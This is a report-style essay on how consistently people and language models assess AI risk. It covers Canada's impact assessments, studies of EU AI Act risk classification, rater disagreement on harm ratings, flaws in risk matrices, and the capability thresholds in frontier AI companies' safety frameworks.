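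HUDERIA may well be the more valid method, at least when a careful team uses it. It suggests that any formula for combining the ratings should take account of grave harms to a few people as well as lesser harms to many, whereas in Canada's sum, low scores for data and design can offset a grave harm. A team using HUDERIA can also stop a project over a single finding. But outsiders cannot tell whether a lenient result means that the system is harmless or that the team was lenient.

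Organisations can also get consistent results by copying. Article 27 allows them to rely on earlier assessments of similar cases, including those by the system's supplier. After Dutch public bodies piloted a similar assessment, the Government of the Netherlands (2024) published recommendations that included streamlining the work where several municipalities use the same algorithm. This would avoid a lot of duplicated work, but it would also remove the chance to find out whether municipalities working separately would identify the same risks. If they all adopt the supplier's assessment, their results will match, but they will also repeat any mistakes it contains.

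### How departments carry out the assessments

Canada's immigration department uses an automated system to sort visitor visa applications from abroad by complexity. The system can find an applicant eligible, but only officers can refuse an application. In its impact assessment, the department put the system at Level II and rated its effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", because the system only sorts applications and automates only favourable findings.

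*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared this assessment with applicants' Reddit posts. Many applicants were trying to plan jobs, weddings or family visits while the expected date of their decision kept moving later. One wrote that the official processing time had risen from about 210 days to more than 390. The posts cannot show that the sorting system caused any delay, and only about 5% of the roughly 3,200 posts in the sample were in groups specific to visitor visas. Still, software that sorts applications could easily affect who waits longest, and the department's assessment gave little detail on how the sorting affected outcomes.

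The format encourages thin answers. Das and colleagues found that only nine of the 65 risk questions ask for a long written explanation, and that many of the documents the department cited as safeguards were not public. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) reports the same weakness in a completed assessment of software that reads and evaluates employee reviews. The assessment barely discussed why the software might cause harm. Its mitigation questions asked only whether the department had documented processes for handling unexpected impacts, so the department could answer yes even if those processes were poor.

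Peer review has tended to focus on the automated system. The National Research Council, a federal research agency, reviewed the visa system and called the modelling approach "excellent, simple and clear". It looked mainly at how the department had built and tested the model, and much less at how officers made decisions. It also suggested trying more complex models, but the department declined because they would be harder to explain. At the time of the 2024 draft, the published rules required experts to review only the automated system. The draft added the impact assessment, and under the current guide, reviewers should start with it.

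That improvement does not apply to Level I systems, which are not peer reviewed. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a model used in employment insurance gave it 30 risk points, 29 mitigation points and Level I. Nothing suggests that the department's answers were wrong, but they exempted the model from the review that would have checked them, as happens with every Level I system. A department that understates a system's risks enough can therefore avoid peer review. The World Privacy Forum (2024) notes a similar dependence on self-assessment in AI governance tools from Dubai and Ghana.

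Departments were also slow to start. In the directive's early days, Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cited a newspaper report that only one assessment, submitted by the Treasury Board, had reached the public portal. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* still listed peer review and the timing of publication under "Challenges & Risks".

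None of this is unique to AI. Governments have assessed the impact of new regulations and environmental plans for decades, and the literature review in the Scottish Government's *Impact assessment in governments* found that officials often start late and do the minimum. Starting late may leave little room to consider alternatives.

### The case for deliberation

Defenders of impact assessments can accept much of this criticism and reply that the main benefit comes from doing the assessment, not from the level it assigns. A team that has to state early on who could be harmed, and whether the harm could be undone, may design a better system. It also leaves a record that others can use to hold it to account. Participants in *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (2024) wanted to use such a template to guide design as well as to show compliance before launch. The Canadian rules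 suit use during design, since departments must start the questionnaire when design begins and consult their lawyers even earlier.

The visa system offers some support for this argument. The department kept a type of model that it could explain and left every refusal to an officer, and both choices address concerns in the questionnaire. The published documents do not show whether it made either choice because of the questionnaire. The argument also depends on timing, because a team that fills in the form the week before launch has little left to decide.

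Canada uses the number to decide whether a system needs a peer reviewer, whether a human must make the final decision, and whether ministers get a say. A one-point difference between two teams' results can therefore matter a great deal, though it would hardly matter if deliberation were the only purpose.

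## Whether assessors put the same system in the same legal class

Canada's scheme produces only one assessment of each system. For the EU AI Act, a few research teams have given several people the same descriptions of AI systems and compared the classes they chose. The usual options are prohibited, high-risk, limited-risk (the transparency category) and minimal-risk, though some teams merge the last two.

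The evidence is limited. Three studies measured agreement, with fewer than 40 assessors in total, and all three used drafts of the Act. Other studies examined how many systems have a clear class, or observed people struggling with the rules.

### Business systems without a clear class

appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023) comes from a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in industry. Working with partner companies, it turned the draft Act into four questions: whether something is an AI system, whether the Act applies to it, whether it is prohibited and, if not, whether it is high-risk. It then put these questions to descriptions of 106 systems for ordinary business functions such as marketing, purchasing and customer service.

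One system (1%) was possibly prohibited, 19 (18%) were high-risk, 44 (42%) were low-risk and 42 (40%) were unclear. The high-risk share could be between 18% and 58%, depending on how the unclear systems are classified, while the European Commission had expected 5% to 15%. The uncertainty varied by business function. Nine of the ten human resources systems were high-risk and 13 of the 14 in marketing and sales were low-risk, but seven of the ten in accounting and finance were unclear.

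appliedAI traced most of the unclear cases to four parts of the draft:

- **Critical infrastructure:** The draft did not settle whether the European or the national definition applied, or which parts of a spread-out system such as a power grid counted as safety components.
- **Employment:** Software that allocates tasks to workers was high-risk, but it was hard to say where allocating a task ends and recommending one begins.
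- **Law enforcement:** A bank has to look for money laundering because the law tells it to. Its software might or might not be working "on behalf of" the authorities.
- **Product safety:** Software that predicts when a machine will fail is often not part of that machine. Nor was it clear whether AI counts as a safety component if a backup would prevent harm when it fails.

Most of these are gaps in definitions that lawmakers can fill, and the 2026 amendments have already narrowed what counts as a safety component. The 40% figure describes a draft from several years ago, so it may well be too high for the current Act. appliedAI also had a stake in the result, since it was lobbying for clearer and lighter rules. According to its report, most of the unclear cases looked in discussions with EU institutions as if they could be low-risk, but appliedAI expected companies in doubt to treat them as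 high-risk. Officials and companies would then put the same system in different risk classes.

appliedAI did not measure agreement, because its working group produced one joint answer for each system. Some arithmetic gives an idea of what 42 unclear cases could do. Suppose two assessors agree on all 64 clear systems and each toss a coin between high-risk and low-risk for the other 42. They would agree on about 85 of the 106 systems, or 80%, with a kappa of about 0.59. That is generous to the assessors, who might also disagree about some of the 64.

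### Three experts and a proposed answer

Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues came closer to a direct test in *ExploreGen* (2024). They had GPT-4, then one of the strongest language models, list 138 uses of face recognition and face analysis and classify each under the draft Act. GPT-4 labelled 10 of them prohibited, 66 high-risk and 62 limited or low risk. Three compliance experts then judged each use. They saw GPT-4's label and reasons, and could accept the label, pick another, or say they had too little information.

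GPT-4 gave the same answer as at least two of the three experts 94.5% of the time. The experts agreed with one another much less (Fleiss' kappa = 0.49).

These two numbers are compatible because a majority can accept a label that one expert rejects. If each expert independently accepted GPT-4's label 86% of the time, the majority would accept it for about 95% of uses, but all three would accept it for only 64%. A company normally gets one opinion, so the experts' agreement with one another matters more to it than how often the majority accepted GPT-4's label.

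Even 0.49 is probably too high, because people who see an answer first tend to move towards it. Herdel and colleagues suspect that some of their participants went along with the labels they were shown. To catch careless participants, the study gave one prohibited use a false "low risk" label, but anyone who missed it could stay in the study by passing the two other attention checks.

A sister study, *Good Intentions, Risky Inventions* (Constantinides, Bogucka and colleagues, 2024), gives some idea of how strong this pull may be. It used GPT-4 in the same way for 138 uses of phones and wearable devices. Two of the researchers classified the uses themselves and concluded that GPT-4 was wrong about 15% of them, mostly because it had called high-risk uses low-risk. An outside compliance expert checked the disputed cases and agreed with the researchers. But when three people with legal jobs judged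 each use with GPT-4's label in view, the majority overruled it only about 7% of the time. Roughly half of the errors seem to have gone uncorrected, although some of the raters may have had good reasons to disagree with the researchers. All three raters chose the same class for just 48% of the uses.

Nobody has hidden the label from half of the raters and compared the two groups' answers. It would also help to use different raters. Both teams recruited most or all of theirs through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, selecting people who worked in legal roles and often used AI. A company lawyer who knows the product, and whose employer would pay the fine, might be more careful.

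### Searching recorded video for a suspect

One of the 138 face recognition uses was helping police identify suspects in video footage. GPT-4 classified it as high-risk. Two of the experts said it should be prohibited because it could violate people's privacy. The third said it was limited or low risk because it was "necessary to provide proof and existence of criminal activities".

All three experts were probably wrong about the law, because the ban covers only live identification, while searches of recorded footage are high-risk. The answer could change if, for instance, the police were comparing the footage with a database of faces scraped from the internet, since a separate ban might apply to whoever built that database. But nothing in the description suggested this. The study treated the majority's answer as correct, so it marked GPT-4 down on a case where GPT-4 was probably right.

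The experts also disagreed about values, with two giving more weight to privacy and one to solving crimes. Neither preference is a mistake, but the experts were wrong to consider what the law ought to say, because legislators had already settled that.

Better legal training might fix the problem in this case, since all three experts could have answered "high-risk" without changing their values. But they already had access to GPT-4's reasons, and its classification rested on the distinction between live and recorded video. Training would help even less where the law has no such rule. An assessor who has to decide whether a harm is "significant", or a live search "strictly necessary", must weigh privacy against public safety, and two competent lawyers may weigh them differently.

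Possible harm swayed the experts in other cases too. One objection to GPT-4's "low risk" label for software that checks a bank customer's identity was that the system might see the customer's PIN. The worry is sensible, but it doesn't put the software on the Act's high-risk list, which is a list of uses. Two experts classed robots that use cameras to avoid hitting people as high-risk because a malfunction could endanger lives. In this case the experts may have had the better legal argument, since a safety component of a machine can be high-risk.

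### What a decision tree changed

One way to keep assessors from answering the wrong question is to give them the right ones in order. In *Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach*, Hanif, Constantino Torres and colleagues (2024) built a chart of 20 questions that leads the user to a risk class. They tested it on 16 people who worked in AI-related fields, seven with a legal background and nine without.

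Each person classified four systems using only the relevant parts of the draft Act, then four others using the chart. The team rotated the systems so that eight people judged each one without the chart and eight with it. Four of the eight systems were obvious cases that the draft mentioned, and the other four were cases that earlier writers had found hard to classify.

Accuracy on the obvious cases rose from 65.6% to 71.9%. With 32 answers in each condition, that is a rise from 21 correct answers to 23, which could easily be luck. The percentages that Hanif (2023), in *Enhancing AI Systems Classification Framework*, reports for each class show where the two extra answers came from:

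| Obvious case | Correct class | Correct without chart | Correct with chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote biometric identification of political protesters | Prohibited | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Recognising patients' emotions | High-risk | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Chatbot that talks with people | Limited-risk | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Spam filter | Minimal-risk | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

All of the improvement was in the two lower-risk classes. The group with the chart did slightly worse on the prohibited and high-risk systems, where mistakes matter most. Differences of one answer mean very little, but the study provides no evidence that the chart helps people spot a prohibited system.

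Hanif and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted much like kappa and can be used when assessors rate only some of the cases. A common rule of thumb is to draw even tentative conclusions only when alpha is at least 0.67.

| | Obvious cases, without chart | Obvious cases, with chart | Hard cases, without chart | Hard cases, with chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal background | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
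| Other backgrounds | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.16 | −0.03 |
| Everyone | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.09 |

The chart brought non-lawyers up to roughly the lawyers' level on the obvious cases. On the hard cases, agreement fell in both groups and was no better than chance among non-lawyers. The exact values are uncertain because there were so few people and cases, but all are well below 0.67.

The design of the chart probably explains part of the fall. Its first question is whether the system could cause significant harm to fundamental rights and EU values, which is about as hard to answer as the classification itself. For example, without the chart, most people gave a high-risk label to the robot that records the behaviour of autistic children to assist their treatment. With it, those who answered "yes" to the first question tended to end up at "prohibited", because the children are a vulnerable group,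 while those who answered "no" were sent towards "limited-risk". When an early question depends on judgement, a small difference of opinion can put two people's answers two classes apart.

Participants disagreed about two other hard cases, with or without the chart. One was a system that detects when a truck driver is tired and plays a sound to keep the driver going. Some participants thought it distorted the driver's behaviour, which suggested a ban, while others saw a workplace tool that benefited driver and employer. The other was software that scores how likely an offender is to reoffend. Several lawyers called it prohibited, arguing that repeat offenders were a vulnerable group whom the system would exploit. The draft's list of high-risk uses in law enforcement suggested that it was high-risk instead. The final Act bans predicting crimes solely from profiling or personality, so whether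 the software is prohibited now depends on what data it uses.

Everyone used the chart in the second half of the session. In an earlier conference paper, *Tough Decisions?*, Hanif, Constantino and colleagues acknowledge that people learned as they went along and that the order may have affected the results. Practice would normally make people better, so it may account for some of the small gain in accuracy, but it is less likely to explain the drop in agreement on the hard cases.

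### Practitioners classifying their own systems

Participants in these experiments read descriptions about a sentence long, and some complained that they had to guess at the details. An employee classifying a system at work knows far more about it. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), in *Self-Service or Not?*, studied how such employees classified systems under the Act as adopted, at a company with more than 100,000 staff. They built a web tool with a series of questions, definitions, examples, links to the law and an expert's contact details. They watched 11 employees use it on their own systems, then logged 67 more who used it alone.

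Several of the 11 misread the bans. They considered how somebody might misuse the system instead of what it was intended to do, and this often led them to the wrong class. A team with software that detects fights on trains, for example, could easily imagine an operator using the same cameras to follow passengers. Almost any camera system would look prohibited on that reading.

Schnitzer and colleagues blame the mistake on the wording of Article 5, which focuses more on actions and outcomes than on features of a system. The 2026 bans on sexual deepfakes have since made the mistake harder to avoid. They require a provider to consider what users could foreseeably make with its system, even if the provider never intended it. An assessor now has to consider misuse for those bans and mostly set it aside for several others.

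Afterwards, half of those who answered a follow-up question felt confident about using the tool without help. Only a quarter agreed that the wording of the questions had caused them difficulty, although the researchers had seen people misread it. The figure may be low because the researchers explained some questions when asked. Some people may also not have noticed that they misread a question, in which case their confidence is a poor guide to whether they chose the right class.

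Of the 67 who worked alone, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine of those 21 named the same question, which asks whether any of 20 EU product laws requires an outside body to check the system or the product it belongs to. To answer it, an employee needs to know the scope and procedures of laws on machinery, medical devices and many other products. Somebody who knows the relevant law can usually resolve this kind of difficulty, which has little to do with values.

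Each employee classified a different system, so the study could not measure whether they agreed. The researchers also did not publish how many classifications were correct.

### Language models as classifiers

A company could have a language model do the classifying, as Herdel's and Constantinides' teams did with GPT-4. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this with 339 short scenarios, each labelled with one of four risk classes. The team tested Mistral Small 3.2, a small open model, and let it look up relevant articles of the Act before answering.

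| Class | Scenarios | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| High-risk | 86 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Limited-risk | 84 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Minimal-risk | 99 | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.45 |

Precision is the share of the model's labels for a class that were correct, recall is the share of the scenarios in a class that the model labelled correctly, and F1 combines the two. The model did well on clearly banned scenarios but correctly labelled only 29% of the minimal-risk ones. It labelled far too many systems as limited-risk.

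The answer key may cause some of the trouble at that boundary. Davvetas and colleagues tied limited risk to the Act's transparency duties and also to Article 10, on data quality, which applies to high-risk systems. The key also allows only one class per scenario, although the Act's classes overlap. Gil Gasiola argues in *Rebuilding the pyramid* that the pyramid of four risk levels is not a comprehensive classification, and a test built on the pyramid has the same problem. Confusing limited with minimal risk is at least a minor mistake, since it might only lead a company to add a notice it didn't need.

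The good scores for prohibited systems deserve more suspicion. Another language model wrote the scenarios, and its instructions said that each one in this class must "clearly violate" a ban and fall under none of the exceptions. One scenario describes a "subconscious influence engine" that nudges shoppers "without their conscious awareness". A company is unlikely to describe its own product that way. An assessor can recognise such a scenario largely by matching its words to those of Article 5, without the harder work of deciding what a vaguely described sales tool does to its users.

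A benchmark of mostly clear cases overstates reliability because it leaves out most of the cases that assessors get wrong. Suppose an assessor is right about 95% of clear cases and 60% of borderline ones. The assessor would score 93% on a benchmark with 5% borderline cases, but 81% on a workload like appliedAI's, where 40% of the systems were unclear. The 60% figure is meaningful only if borderline cases have a correct answer, and they may not have one until a court rules.

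Some scenarios are still borderline. One system shows "barely perceptible visual prompts" to sell subscription upgrades, and whether that counts as subliminal is debatable. Another manipulates social media content to influence voters, which could be high-risk or prohibited. Each scenario has only one label, so a model that picks the other defensible answer is marked wrong.

The benchmark also contains a much larger share of banned systems than a company would meet. They make up 21% of its scenarios, but at most one of appliedAI's 106 systems was prohibited. The model wrongly flagged about 10 of the 269 scenarios that were not prohibited, or just under 4%. If its error rates stayed the same and only one system in 106 were banned, fewer than one in five of the systems it flagged would be banned. The model could still be useful for a first pass if somebody checked the systems it flagged.

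Davvetas and colleagues call the trial a showcase rather than a proper evaluation, and want legal experts to validate the dataset. Mistral Small 3.2 and GPT-4 are also far weaker than the best models of late 2026, which would probably do better on clear cases. A stronger model may be more consistent on unclear cases, but consistent answers can all contain the same mistakes, as copied impact assessments can.

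### Help that people like and help that works

All 16 participants in Hanif's experiment said the chart helped them, including those who seem to have agreed less because of it. The chart sped up classification for people who didn't know the Act and slowed it for those who did. So people saying that an aid helped them is weak evidence that it improved their answers.

The same caution applies to the company tool. Its users opened the definitions and examples most often. They rated access to an expert most highly, although only six of the 67 clicked to see the contact details, and they found links to the text of the Act least useful. These results show what help people want when they are stuck. Schnitzer and colleagues recommend an official catalogue of classified systems and conclude that such support leads to more consistent classification, but they never compared people who had support with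 people who did not.

Nobody has yet shown that examples, definitions or expert contact produce more correct answers under the Act, but there are good reasons to expect examples to work. The Commission's example of the smiling employee settles a question that the word "infer" leaves open. An expert could also quickly tell an employee which product laws require an outside check. A fairly cheap trial could give the same borderline systems to two randomly chosen groups, show the examples to only one, and compare how accurate each group is and how often its members agree.

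Training people together on shared written instructions looks more promising, though the evidence comes from a different task. Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues split the Act's rules for high-risk systems into 87 requirements (*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, 2026). Four raters sorted these by whether they mainly addressed a risk specific to AI, a management process or documentation. The raters first practised on 21 of the requirements, discussing their disagreements and revising the instructions after each round until agreement passed a set level. They then classified all 87 and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.69.

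That is well above the 0.49 in the face recognition study, but comparing the two could be misleading. These raters were sorting sentences of law into types, which is probably easier than deciding whether a product is banned. They all worked in AI engineering or research at the same institution, and they had already discussed nearly a quarter of the requirements in the final set. Agreement was lowest, at 0.61, on whether a requirement addressed a risk specific to AI, the category that called for the most judgement. The researchers point out that agreement within such a similar group shows that people can apply the instructions consistently, not that their answers are correct.

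## Why assessors rate the same risk differently

Insurance underwriters price risk for a living and can consult records of past claims. In an exercise psychologists call a noise audit, researchers asked 48 underwriters at a large insurer to price the same cases. Executives expected the quotes to differ by about 10%, according to Insurance Thought Leadership. *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, reports that the median difference was 55%. One underwriter might quote $9,500 for a policy and another $16,700.

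People who assess AI systems seldom have anything like claims records. They disagree about how likely and how severe a harm is, as well as about a system's legal class, and they do so for at least five reasons. Suppose two people are rating the risk of a companion chatbot:

| Cause | How the two might differ | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | One assumes the users are adults, the other that many are teenagers | Finding out who uses it |
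| Vague wording | They read "serious emotional harm" differently | A definition with examples |
| Different expectations | One thinks lonely users will drop their friends, the other that they will gain confidence | Following users over time |
| Different values | They expect the same effects, but only one considers dependence on a machine a grave harm | A decision by somebody with the authority to make it |
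| Inconsistency within one person | Either might give a different rating next month | Rating it more than once |

In practice the causes overlap, and the ratings alone seldom reveal which one is responsible.

### Guessing what people will do with a system

Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) built *Farsight*, a tool that prompts people to think about harm while they develop an application on top of a language model. To test it, they asked 42 Google employees to list the harms that four applications could cause, including an email rewriter and a maths tutor. The employees listed 895 different harms. Seven raters with experience in responsible AI, four of whom co-wrote the paper, then judged how likely and how severe the harms were. Three of the seven rated each harm on two four-point scales.

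The average weighted kappa between pairs of raters was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, which means agreement was barely better than chance. Weighted kappa counts a one-point difference as a smaller disagreement than a three-point one.

The raters were closer than this suggests. The paper includes a random sample of the harms, 21 of them for the email rewriter. On 16 of those 21, all three likelihood ratings were within one point of each other. Kappa tends to be low when most ratings are the same, and 43 of the 63 likelihood ratings were a 3. But the raters did not single out the same harms as worse than the rest, and anyone deciding which risks to act on needs to know which harms are worse.

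Raters sometimes disagreed widely. One employee suggested that a faulty article summariser could damage journalists' reputations. The three raters scored the likelihood of this harm as 1, 4 and 3, and its severity as 1, 3 and 4. Wang and colleagues suggest that one rater may have known more about how journalists use such tools, in which case missing information would explain the disagreement. The raters might also have known the same facts but disagreed about whether an editor would catch the mistake.

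Expectations differed more clearly among the employees who listed the harms. The tool suggested that personnel departments might use a toxicity classifier, which flags abusive text, to screen job applicants. Some employees imagined it searching applicants' social media, while others could only picture it reading cover letters. They also disagreed about what counts as harm. Some thought it mattered that students without the maths tutor might feel left behind, while others saw no reason to consider people who never use the product.

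### Coin tosses and changes of mind

The best evidence on vague wording and inconsistency in one person's ratings comes from computer security. Security teams around the world use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to rate the severity of software flaws. For *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to score known flaws.

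One of the system's questions, called Scope, asks whether a flaw lets an attacker affect anything beyond the component that contains it. The researchers analysed the answers for five flaws. According to the official examples, the correct answer was "yes" for two and "no" for three. For each flaw, about 60% of participants answered "no" and 40% answered "yes", so their answers barely depended on which flaw they were rating.

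Years of experience with the system made no measurable difference to accuracy. People who consulted the official documents while scoring were more accurate, but more than 30% of participants had never opened them. Better definitions would probably help, but only if assessors read them.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same items again. In 51 of the 118 cases (43%), they chose a different severity level. The new level was higher 27 times and lower 24 times, so they had not simply become stricter. The rate of change is probably lower in everyday work, because the researchers had picked items that were hard to score. Differences in values or training between these professionals can't explain the changes, because each person's scores were compared only with their own earlier ones. Wang's raters judged each harm only once, so some of their disagreement may also have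 come from individual raters being inconsistent.

### Three psychiatrists, three principles

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) studied mental health, a field in which experts have strong reasons to be careful. They wrote 90 messages like those a person with a mental health problem might send to a chatbot, and collected replies from four language models. Three psychiatrists rated all 360 replies on eight five-point scales, two for the likelihood and severity of harm and the rest for qualities such as empathy. Before rating, the psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together going over the scales and practising on examples.

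The intraclass correlation for a single rater was 0.27, so only about 27% of the variation in scores came from real differences between replies. The correlation was even lower for the two harm scales, at 0.16 for likelihood and 0.19 for severity. By a common rule of thumb, anything below 0.40 is poor.

The psychiatrists disagreed most where a bad reply could do the most damage. Their ratings deviated from the average by about 0.60 points for replies that risked encouraging suicidal thoughts or reinforcing hallucinations, and by 0.46 points for replies about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The gap in disagreement between suicide and ADHD is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only about 0.14 points, and they disagreed a lot about everything.

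In interviews afterwards, each assessor described a different principle. The first asked whether a reply could hurt someone, and was fairly lenient with replies that could not. The second worried that a safe but cold reply would make the person close the chat and never try again. The third thought that a reply suited to one culture could be wrong for another, and wanted the model to say outright that it was an AI and not a professional.

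The scores for "boundaries", meaning how clear a reply is about the limits of AI, fit this account closely. The third psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a 2 out of 5. The first psychiatrist gave 170 replies a 4, and the third gave 163 of those a 2. A rater following a firm rule would produce such a regular pattern, unlike a careless or tired one.

The evidence on the harm scales is less clear. Jafari and colleagues describe all eight scales as running from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), yet they interpret the third psychiatrist's very high harm scores as a sign of greater concern. If 5 did mean "best", that psychiatrist considered the replies less harmful than the other two did. The study also has only three raters, chosen for their different backgrounds, so it cannot show how common each principle is among psychiatrists.

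The psychiatrists' ratings also differed because they saw only a single exchange, with no patient history. The second psychiatrist said of the person receiving the reply, "I might imagine a different person than you do."

Values cause similar disagreements in other professions. In *Noise*, Sibony and Sunstein describe a judge who is generally lenient but harsher than a usually stricter colleague when the victim was especially vulnerable or the defendant is a repeat offender. The two judges would therefore rank the same ten offenders differently. Sibony and Sunstein consider this kind of difference the largest source of inconsistency in many cases. The same kind of difference divided the experts who argued about whether police should search recorded video for a suspect.

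### Why averaging does not settle it

Averaging works well when assessors are estimating the same thing and err in different directions, because their errors partly cancel out. It seems to work even for the psychiatrists, whose average score had a reliability of 0.53, about twice that of a single rater.

When a reply refers the user to a doctor without mentioning that it comes from an AI, the first psychiatrist gives it a 4 for boundaries and the third gives it a 2. The average is 3, but neither of them believes the reply deserves a 3. One thinks it does enough, and the other thinks it lacks something essential. If somebody who shared the first psychiatrist's view replaced the third, the average would rise to 4 without any change to the reply.

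Recruiting more psychiatrists would make the average rating steadier, but the average would still depend on the mix of principles among the recruits. Whoever chose the panel would therefore partly determine the result, perhaps without realising it. Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their approach before they start, and keeping the ratings from each approach separate.

They also doubt that more discussion would help, because one psychiatrist would have to abandon a defensible principle. That seems right if the psychiatrists have to settle the matter themselves. But a regulator or a company could decide that every reply must include a statement that it comes from an AI. All three psychiatrists could then check for that statement, and they would agree nearly every time, whatever they thought of the rule. The people who write the rule would still have to argue about values.

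### Evidence that both assessors can open

*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) got much better agreement by telling assessors exactly where to look. Two people independently rated 15 security controls in each of two open-source programs for running AI models, KServe and vLLM, on a scale from 0 (missing) to 3 (strong).

Of the 30 pairs of scores, 18 (60%) matched exactly and 29 (96.7%) were within one level. The weighted kappa was 0.73, compared with 0.14 and 0.09 in the Farsight study, calculated with the same formula.

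For each control, the researchers listed the files that count as evidence. To check whether a project specifies exact versions of the outside software it relies on, for example, an assessor opens the files that list this software. The two assessors gave identical scores on that control for both programs. A control with no evidence scores 0, and half of the 18 exact matches were zeros. Neither assessor had to imagine a user, predict an attacker's actions, or weigh one harm against another.

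Assessors agreed less when a project's documentation described a good practice but no file proved that the project followed it. This is a known problem with vulnerability scanning, the one control on which the assessors differed by two levels. They would probably have disagreed more if they had used all 62 controls in the full method, because the researchers tested only those visible in public code, which left out matters such as incident drills and checks on suppliers. Agreement about files also does not prove that a program is secure, since a project can have all the right files and still be easy to attack.

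Differences of one level can change the final result if the decision has a cut-off, although Huang and colleagues think they are unlikely to have much effect. If a rule required at least level 2 on each control, these two assessors would reach opposite verdicts on five of the 30. The researchers' own method has a cut-off at 0, because a 0 on an essential control can be enough to give an attack the highest feasibility rating, however strong the other protections are. On seven of the 30, one assessor gave a 0 and the other did not.

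The same reasoning probably applies to tests of what a model can do. Two assessors should easily agree on a model's score, but find it harder to agree on whether that score means the model is dangerous.

### How a grid magnifies small differences

Many organisations combine likelihood and severity in a risk matrix, a grid that assigns a priority level to each pair of ratings, often by multiplying them. Suppose a company rejects any system that scores 8 or more. An assessor who rates likelihood 2 and severity 3 gets a score of 6 and approves the system. A colleague who rates each just one point higher, at 3 and 4, gets 12 and rejects it.

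The published Farsight ratings show how often this could happen, although the raters did not use a grid. One of the 21 email harms was that the rewriter might get a name or a time wrong and embarrass the sender. All three raters gave it a likelihood of 3, but they rated its severity 2, 3 and 3. Multiplying likelihood by severity gives 6, 9 and 9, so one rater would accept the risk and two would reject it.

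On 13 of the 21 harms, the three raters never differed by more than one point on either scale. A cut-off at 8 would still have split them on 10 of those 13, and on 17 of the 21 overall. Most of the ratings were 2s and 3s, so a one-point difference on one scale could move a score from 6 (2 × 3) to 9 (3 × 3), across the cut-off. With a cut-off at 10, they would have split on only seven. A company could therefore make its assessors look more consistent by moving the cut-off, without learning anything about which risks it ought to reject.

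A grid can also mislead when everybody agrees on the ratings. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, analysed the mathematics and concluded that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. One reason is that each cell covers a wide range. Take a four-by-four grid with equal bands of 25 percentage points for likelihood and €25 million for losses:

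| Hazard | Chance | Loss | Expected loss | Ratings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 26% | €26 million | €6.8 million | 2 × 2 | 4 |
| B | 49% | €49 million | €24.0 million | 2 × 2 | 4 |
| C | 52% | €30 million | €15.6 million | 3 × 2 | 6 |
| D | 24% | €95 million | €22.8 million | 1 × 4 | 4 |

Hazards A and B get the same score, although B's expected loss is more than three times A's. C scores higher than D, although D's expected loss is almost 50% larger than C's. A company that rejected anything scoring 5 or more would reject C and accept both worse hazards, B and D.

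Cox found that risk matrices do worst when the more severe hazards are less likely. They can then be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than choosing at random. A company that puts everyday chatbot mistakes and help with a biological weapon on the same grid is likely to have this problem. It would also have to rate the chance of an attack that has never happened, and two assessors could easily differ on that by more than one point.

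## Thresholds that AI companies write for themselves

The companies that build the most capable AI models mostly describe abilities that would make such an attack easier, rather than rating the chance of one. They promise that if a model reaches one of these capability thresholds, they will have particular safeguards in place before going further. A company's published collection of these promises is its frontier safety framework. Anthropic wrote the first one in 2023, and a later comparison by the evaluation nonprofit METR, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, counted twelve developers with one.

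OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI works out how a model could contribute to harm on that scale, then describes the ability the model would need. Each dangerous capability has two levels, High and Critical. Models at the High level need safeguards before release, and those at the Critical level also need them during development. OpenAI had not yet specified safeguards strong enough for Critical models, so under version 2 it must halt development until it has.

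Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), staff also set "alert thresholds" a safety margin below the critical levels, so that they notice a model getting close before the next full assessment. If a model reaches an alert threshold but staff judge the risk acceptable and the critical level still distant, they may move the alert threshold.

An if-then promise lets a company avoid arguing about probabilities when it most wants to release a model, but much then depends on how the promise is worded. Under Google's rules, a model that reaches none of the thresholds poses an acceptable risk by definition, so the formal finding on whether a model has reached a threshold can also settle whether its risk is acceptable.

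### Who makes the threshold decision

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, recommends which safeguards a model needs. It also approves the threat models, the imagined routes to harm on which the thresholds are based. The group can recommend a delay, AINews reports. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. These rules come from version 2, dated April 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was preparing another version in August 2026.

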